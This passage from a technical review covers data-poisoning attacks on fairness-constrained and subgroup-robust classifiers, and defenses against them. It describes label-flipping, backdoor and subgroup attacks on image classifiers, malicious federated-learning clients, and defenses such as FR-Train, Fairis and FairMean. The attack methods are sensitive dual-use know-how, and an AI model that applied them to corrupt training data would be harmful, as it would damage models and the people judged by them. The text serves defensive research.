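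All of these results assume that the classifier worth recovering is fair. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) notes that Blum and Stangl's unbiased population meets this assumption by construction. In *Does enforcing fairness mitigate biases caused by subpopulation shift?*, Maity, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a related problem, in which some groups are underrepresented in training. They also describe cases where enforcing fairness lowers performance.

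### What an attacker changes

The formula's terms cancel only if the errors are independent of the features within each group and label. An attacker can violate this condition by relabeling only strong applicants, or only weak ones, so that the best classifier no longer looks fair.

The table applies different errors to group B's records in the example. It assumes that the learner can randomize and must satisfy equal opportunity exactly. Accuracy is measured against the true outcomes.

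| Errors in group B's records | Best classifier's recorded true positive rate in B | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 repayers relabeled, evenly | 80% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| 400 strong repayers relabeled | 67% | 74.0% | 77.6% |
| 200 strong repayers relabeled | 75% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| 200 weak repayers relabeled | 100% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| 200 weak defaulters recorded as repayers | 67% | 80.0% | 77.6% |

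When the attacker relabels 400 strong repayers, the best classifier seems to miss too many qualified people in group B. The learner compensates by approving 40 percent of the group's weak applicants, most of whom will default. The constraint no longer corrects the data, but it still limits the damage to 2.4 points, compared with 6 for the unconstrained learner.

With 200 relabeled people, the unconstrained learner now does better. It changes its decisions only if the attacker relabels more than 300 strong repayers, so it loses nothing. The fair learner has to respond to any gap, however small. If the relabeled people are strong applicants, it approves some weak ones. If they are weak applicants, the best classifier seems to favor group B, so the fair learner rejects a fifth of the group's strong applicants.

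A fairness constraint can help or hurt against the same kind of attack, depending on how many labels the attacker changes. It helps when the changes are enough to flip the unconstrained learner's decision, and it hurts when they are too few to do that but enough to distort a group's statistics. The attack in the last row resembles the one Blum and colleagues used for their square-root bound, except that it relabels records instead of adding them.

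### Random errors in both directions

Label errors that don't depend on the features can also do harm if some defaulters are recorded as repayers. Sharma and Deshpande show that the recorded true positive rate then mixes the real true and false positive rates. If 30 percent of all labels in group B are flipped at random, 700 of the 1,000 recorded repayers really repaid and 300 did not. The best classifier's recorded true positive rate is $0.7 \times 80 + 0.3 \times 20 = 62$ percent, below group A's 80 percent. Enforcing equal opportunity then lowers true accuracy to 77.2 percent, compared with 80 percent for the unconstrained learner.

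Wang, Liu and Levy (2020), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, found a similar effect on Adult. They flipped 30 percent of women's labels in both directions and left men's labels unchanged. Compared with unconstrained training, requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy more for men (from 80.4 to 73.0 percent) than for women (from 91.6 to 88.3 percent).

### Experiments with uniform bias

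Blum and Stangl assume unlimited data. In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) simulated under-representation to see how much data the correction needs in practice. They trained a logistic regression with seven parameters under equalized odds and measured how often it agreed with the best classifier. Average agreement was 84 percent with 300 training records, 94 percent with 3,000 and 98 percent with 30,000. With 3,000 records, the unconstrained model came closer to the best classifier than the constrained one if no more than a fifth of the minority group's positive records were missing.

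Even the best classifier was wrong 40 percent of the time on the simulated task, and an easier task might need less data. Still, both of Chang and colleagues' training sets were much smaller than 30,000 records. The result also depended heavily on the assumption of equal base rates. When the best classifier approved 80 percent of the majority and 50 percent of the minority, the fair model agreed with it on only 42 percent of the minority group.

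Sharma, Deshpande and Shah (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, injected the same two biases into the training data of Adult, COMPAS and two financial data sets, and left the test data unchanged. They varied the share of missing records and relabeled up to 90 percent of the disadvantaged group's positive examples. Many fair classifiers became less accurate and less fair. Two reweighting methods and the reductions approach remained stable. Ordinary logistic regression was also stable, though less so, and was often fairer than many of the fair classifiers.

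The reductions approach lost 20 points of accuracy on COMPAS under Chang and colleagues' sampling attack. The two studies prepared the data differently, but the contrast between their results fits the theory that a method can tolerate a lot of uniform bias and still be vulnerable to a much smaller number of records chosen by an attacker.

Real data sets seldom include both biased and accurate labels. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used one that has both, containing records of 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how each student would perform, then tested them on the students' actual results. Fairer models were less accurate at predicting the guesses but more accurate at predicting the results. This is the most direct evidence here that fairness methods can correct human bias, although it comes from one small data set.

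Label bias also seems to be a more serious problem than under-representation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that it reduced fairness considerably more. Once a fifth of the disadvantaged group's positive labels had been flipped, leaving the group out of the training data tended to produce fairer models than including it.

One of Roh and colleagues' results on COMPAS suggests the same for deliberate attacks. Label flips that harmed the unconstrained model did not reduce the accuracy of the fair model trained on reweighted examples. However, they chose the flips to lower accuracy, not to exploit the reweighting.

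## Defending a learner that must also be fair

Methods that help small groups and defenses against poisoning tend to work against each other. Poisoned records and genuine records from a small group are both rare, and a model fits both badly. Giving such records more weight therefore also strengthens the poison, while filtering them out removes some of the small group's genuine records. The defenses below avoid this problem by using extra information, such as a few trusted records or a limit on how much of the data an attacker controls.

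### Giving more weight to records that are hard to fit

*Like Oil and Water* tested this conflict on image classifiers trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. Waterbirds has 4,795 training photographs of water birds and land birds. Its smallest group is water birds on land, at 1.2 percent of the photographs. CelebA has 162,770 faces, which the model sorts by hair color, and 0.9 percent of them are blond men.

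The experiments used two methods meant to improve accuracy on small groups without labels showing which images belong to them. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a network, collects the images it gets wrong, and trains a second network on data that repeat those images 50 or 100 times. GEORGE clusters images by a network's internal features, then trains a new network to do well on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

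The attacker poisoned 1 or 2 percent of the training set. In every test, the methods picked out 98 to 100 percent of the poisoned images as members of a small group. They also picked out 93 to 97 percent of the images from the real smallest group, and at most 12.5 percent of those from the large groups. On Waterbirds, 48 poisoned images repeated 100 times count as much as the whole original training set.

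To measure the effect of the extra weight, the researchers also ran each method with the poison left in the training set but excluded by hand from the repeated images or small clusters.

| Method and data | Attack | Success without extra weight | Success with extra weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, CelebA | Backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | Backdoor | 0.4% | 15.8% |
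| JTT, Waterbirds | Subgroup | 0.8% | 31.4% |
| JTT, Waterbirds | Gradient matching | 13.3% | 20.0% |

For the subgroup attack, success is the relative drop in the targeted group's accuracy. The last row is weak evidence because gradient matching, which aligns the poison's training gradient with the attacker's, had only five target images here, so the difference amounts to one image in one of three runs. More repetition did not always help the attacker. On Waterbirds, the backdoor worked 67 percent of the time when JTT repeated images 20 times, but 20 percent of the time when it repeated them 100 times.

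Under a subgroup attack on CelebA with 1 percent poison, the targeted group's accuracy fell by 14 percent with JTT and by 0.1 percent with an unconstrained model. But JTT's accuracy on its worst group was still 78 percent, compared with 45 percent for the unconstrained model. At 2 percent poison, the worst-group accuracies were much closer, at 48 percent for JTT and 46 percent for the unconstrained model.

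### What the impossibility result proves

The paper also proves that ranking images by loss cannot protect a small group from this problem. Suppose a network gives the true label an average probability of 95 percent in the group that is easiest to fit and 30 percent in the smallest group. An attacker copies images from the easiest group and flips their labels. With two classes, the network gives the flipped labels an average probability of 5 percent, so the poison is harder to fit than any genuine group. The proof assumes that there is too little poison for the network to learn the flipped labels well.

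That statement is about averages. To show that a single poisoned image probably has a higher loss than a single image from the small group, the paper assumes that the network's probabilities vary equally, and only slightly, within each set of images. For 90 percent certainty in this example, the standard deviation of these probabilities must be below about 0.03, which is a demanding condition.

The theorem is also narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that a method that upweights the images with the highest losses will upweight the poison first. But if the poison reliably had the highest losses, a developer could discard those images and upweight the ones just below them. An attacker who expected this could choose other images, but the theorem covers only flipped labels from the easiest group.

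### Filtering out records that are hard to fit

The researchers then tested EPIc, a defense that repeatedly removes training images whose gradients are unlike those of other images. It stopped the backdoor and subgroup attacks almost completely, but it removed images from the smallest group at about the same rate as poison. On a tenth of CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was 54.8 percent when the researchers prevented EPIc from removing small-group images and 40.5 percent when they did not. Overall accuracy was 94 percent in both cases, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the drop.

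This is the largest drop measured with EPIc. On Waterbirds the drop was at most 7 points, and on all of CelebA it was 2 points, less than the variation between runs.

The researchers combined the two kinds of method by using EPIc to flag suspicious images and keeping JTT from repeating them. Bringing the backdoor's success rate below 1 percent this way lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points. When they instead flagged exactly the poisoned images by hand, the success rate was also below 1 percent, but worst-group accuracy stayed above 80 percent. A model can therefore resist the backdoor and keep high worst-group accuracy if the developer can identify the poison.

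None of these methods imposes a fairness constraint. JTT and GEORGE try to raise the worst group's accuracy without requiring any statistic to be equal across groups. Like them, the reductions approach gives records from small subgroups more influence. But equalized odds can also force a learner to make worse predictions for the majority, which caused much of the damage on COMPAS. These experiments show that giving rare records more influence can help an attacker, but they don't show how much a fairness constraint adds to the vulnerability.

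### A small set of trusted records

A developer who has checked some records can use them to tell poison from genuine rarity. FR-Train, the defense that Roh and colleagues proposed, trains a classifier against two other networks. One tries to guess a person's group from the classifier's prediction. The other receives either a training record with the classifier's prediction or a trusted record with its real label, and tries to guess which it has. The classifier minimizes

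$$\ell_{\text{acc}} + \lambda_1\, I(\text{group};\, \text{prediction}) + \lambda_2\, I(\text{source};\, \text{record and label})$$

where $\ell_{\text{acc}}$ is the ordinary training loss and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when one quantity reveals nothing about the other. How well each network can guess determines the corresponding term. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes the classifier toward demographic parity, and the $\lambda_2$ term pushes its predictions toward the pattern in the trusted labels. FR-Train also uses the second network's output to give suspicious training records less weight.

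The table gives accuracy before and after the attack described earlier, in which Roh and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the training labels, all in one group. The "approval ratio" is the lower of the two groups' approval rates divided by the higher, so 1 means demographic parity.

| Data | Unconstrained | Unconstrained, with trusted records | FR-Train | FR-Train's approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
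| Synthetic | 88.5% to 81.9% | 87.6% to 86.9% | 80.7% to 81.4% | 0.82 to 0.83 |
| COMPAS | 67.4% to 63.1% | 68.0% to 64.6% | 67.6% to 67.0% | 0.84 to 0.85 |
| Adult | 84.7% to 81.9% | 84.6% to 84.0% | 82.4% to 80.9% | 0.83 to 0.85 |

FR-Train lost less accuracy than the undefended unconstrained model on all three data sets. Compared with an unconstrained model that also had trusted records, it lost less accuracy on COMPAS but slightly more on Adult. Cleaning the data before training a fair model was unreliable. On the synthetic data, one fair model had 53 percent accuracy with cleaning and 76 percent without it.

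Most of the benefit on COMPAS came from reducing the weight of suspicious records. Without that step, accuracy under attack was 62.4 percent. On synthetic data, FR-Train kept about 80 percent accuracy when 40 percent of the labels were flipped, but the approval ratio fell to 0.77.

The table somewhat overstates FR-Train's performance. When Roh and colleagues repeated the attack with ten random seeds, FR-Train's average accuracy was 65.3 percent on COMPAS and 79.6 percent on Adult. Most of the benefit also comes from the trusted records, which amount to 5 percent of the training set in the real-data experiments. A fair model trained on them alone reached about 80 percent accuracy on Adult, with an approval ratio of about 0.8.

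Trusted labels don't have to be very accurate, apparently as long as the attacker has not touched them. For COMPAS and Adult, Roh and colleagues paid online workers three cents an answer to guess each label from the person's features, and averaged up to 11 answers per label. The resulting labels were about as accurate as a logistic regression, which on COMPAS is right only 66 percent of the time. Using the true labels instead barely changed FR-Train's accuracy.

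The test leaves out the hardest cases. The attacker chose the flips without considering the defense, and the constraint under attack was demographic parity. Roh and colleagues extended FR-Train to equalized odds, which seems to be the easiest constraint to exploit, but they report results for that version only on clean data.

### A constraint that allows for the attacker's budget

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* presents a method that needs no trusted records, but the learner must know an upper limit on the fraction $\alpha$ of records the adversary can corrupt. The adversary sees the whole training set, chooses which records to corrupt, and changes their recorded groups. This is harder to withstand than malicious noise, where chance decides which records the adversary controls. The guarantees also hold if the adversary can change labels and features.

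The method measures fairness by the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest, and the lender wants this ratio to be at least $\tau$. The method assumes that the best fair classifier does reasonably well on every group. For approval rates, this means that the approved members of each group make up at least a fraction $m$ of the whole population. If the smallest group is a fifth of the population and the classifier approves half of that group, $m$ can be 0.1.

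The learner then minimizes training error under two conditions, shown here without a small allowance for sampling error:

$$\frac{\min_g q_g}{\max_g q_g} \;\ge\; \tau\left(\frac{1-\alpha/m}{1+\alpha/m}\right)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr[\text{approved and in group } g] \;\ge\; m-\alpha \;\text{ for every } g$$

where $q_g$ is group $g$'s approval rate on the corrupted data. The first condition loosens the fairness requirement enough that the attacker cannot disqualify the best fair classifier. The second rules out classifiers whose apparent fairness is easy to fake. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 applicants are in group B, and the attacker relabels 100 approved people from group A as members of B. If the classifier approves 1,000 people in B, its approval rate there rises only from 50 to 52 percent. If it approves 50, the rate almost triples, from 2.5 to 7.1 percent.

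With enough data, the learner's error exceeds that of the best fair classifier by at most about $2\alpha$, and its fairness ratio falls short of $\tau$ by at most about

$$\frac{8\alpha\tau}{m-2\alpha}$$

The method guarantees an accuracy loss of the same order as the loss without any fairness constraint. This includes equal opportunity, where a learner that must be exactly fair can lose on the order of $\sqrt{\alpha}$. In the earlier example with a 10 percent group, the poison lowered a perfect classifier's apparent true positive rate there to 83 percent, and exact fairness reduced accuracy by 5 points. Here $m$ is 0.05 and $\alpha$ is about 1 percent, so the loosened condition accepts any ratio above about 0.44, and the learner keeps the perfect classifier. Unlike randomized classifiers, which limit the damage while still enforcing the constraint exactly, this method protects accuracy by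 enforcing the constraint less strictly.

The fairness guarantee is much weaker. With $\tau = 0.8$ and $m = 0.1$, the possible shortfall is 0.8 when $\alpha$ is 1 percent, so the theorem guarantees nothing. When $\alpha$ is 0.1 percent, the ratio is at least 0.73. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to be less than half of $m$, so it does not apply to Chang and colleagues' COMPAS experiments, where the smallest subgroup made up 7.2 percent of the clean records and the attacker supplied 9.1 percent of the training set.

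Better guarantees are possible, but they have limits. When $\tau = 0.8$ and there is no minimum like $m$, no learner choosing from a reasonably rich set of classifiers can guarantee both an error within 50 percentage points of the best and an approval ratio above 0.5, however small $\alpha$ is. Even with the minimum, no learner can guarantee an accuracy loss below $\alpha$, and one that guaranteed a fairness shortfall well below the order of $\alpha/m$ could lose nearly 25 percentage points of accuracy.

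On COMPAS, with the recorded gender changed for 3.5 percent of people, the method reached approval ratios of 0.92 and 0.91 under two attacks, with accuracies of 60 and 61 percent. An unconstrained model had a ratio of 0.80 and an accuracy of 67 percent. Post-processing was more accurate but less fair under one attack (65 percent and 0.87), and worse on both measures under the other (58 percent and 0.83). The method's advantage was clearer on synthetic data with group membership changed for 5 percent of examples. The accuracy of a method designed for random errors in group membership fell from 100 to 80 percent, while the accuracy of this method stayed above 99 percent at the same ratio.

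### Corrupted updates in federated learning

In federated learning, several clients, such as banks, each train on their own records and send model updates to a server, which combines them. An attacker who controls a client can corrupt its updates directly, by training for a different goal or sending arbitrary numbers, even if the client's data are genuine. Data poisoning is more limited, because the client still follows the training procedure and sends whatever update the corrupted data produce.

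*Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning* (Kasyap, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on the model updates that clients send. The malicious client minimizes its ordinary loss minus a multiple of the fairness gap, so it trains a model that is accurate but as unfair as possible. The table shows the demographic parity gap on Adult with ten clients. Accuracy changed by less than 2 points in every case.

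| How the server combines updates | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FairFed | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| FairTrade | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

FairFed, which adjusts each client's weight according to its fairness, gave no protection. FairTrade has each client train under a fairness constraint, and its gap with two attackers was far smaller than the gap under plain averaging with no attackers. The 90 percent increase in disparity mentioned earlier comes from this attack on another data set, where the gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010. Kasyap and colleagues got 90 percent by dividing the increase by the final value.

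*Fairis* limits such a client's influence. Each client reports a fairness gap $\Delta_k$ measured on its own data, and the server gives it a weight proportional to $c - \Delta_k$, where $c$ is slightly above 1. With $c = 1.01$ and three clients, a client with a gap of 0.85 gets 9 percent of the total weight if the other two each have a gap of 0.22. The server also caps the size of every update. The paper proves that a client can move the shared model by at most its weight times the cap, a limit that shrinks as its reported gap grows.

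On a set of Taiwanese credit records, the attacker's weight fell to 0.048, compared with 0.210 when clients were weighted by how much data they had. Against an attacker who kept accuracy within 4 points of normal, the weight was 41 to 54 percent lower than under equal weighting. On Adult, honest clients did not benefit, because their own models were already so unfair that the attacker hardly stood out. The guarantee also assumes that every client reports its gap honestly. A client willing to corrupt its model would presumably misreport its gap too, and *Fairis* has no way to check. The paper also does not test FairTrade, which it identifies as the strongest published alternative.

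### Corrupted data in federated learning

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, studied clients that have wrong labels but follow the procedure. Fairness here means similar accuracy for every client, not for demographic groups. Methods with this aim give more weight to clients with high losses, which can include poisoned ones. FairMean multiplies the gradient of a client with loss $z$ by

$$1 + \kappa\,\frac{z}{z + z_0}$$

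where $\kappa$ and $z_0$ are positive constants. The weight rises with the loss but never exceeds $1+\kappa$, so poisoned labels can increase a client's influence only to a limited extent. Zheng and colleagues proved that training approaches a point where the average squared gradient of the honest clients' objective is at most a constant times the square of the share of poisoned clients. Doubling that share quadruples the limit. The theorem does not bound accuracy or fairness directly.

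They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two of ten clients poisoned and very uneven data. The table shows accuracy for the worst-off honest client.

| Method | No attack | Random wrong labels | Classes swapped in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 54.6% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| Unlimited extra weight (q-FFL) | 57.2% | 46.3% | 38.4% |
| q-FFL with extreme values trimmed | 57.2% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| FairMean | 55.9% | 52.0% | 51.0% |

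Trimming extreme values, a standard defense against corrupted updates, had very bad results, probably because it discarded the contributions of honest clients with unusual data. *Like Oil and Water* found a similar effect with a related defense. Taking the median of the clients' updates lowered worst-group accuracy by 24 points but left overall accuracy unchanged.

Even when q-FFL's extra weight was unlimited, the worst-off honest client did better than under plain averaging, and average accuracy was no lower. With JTT, by contrast, extra weight greatly helped the attacker. A likely reason is that JTT repeated almost every poisoned image but few images from the large groups, whereas q-FFL also gave more weight to struggling honest clients, who outnumbered the poisoned ones.
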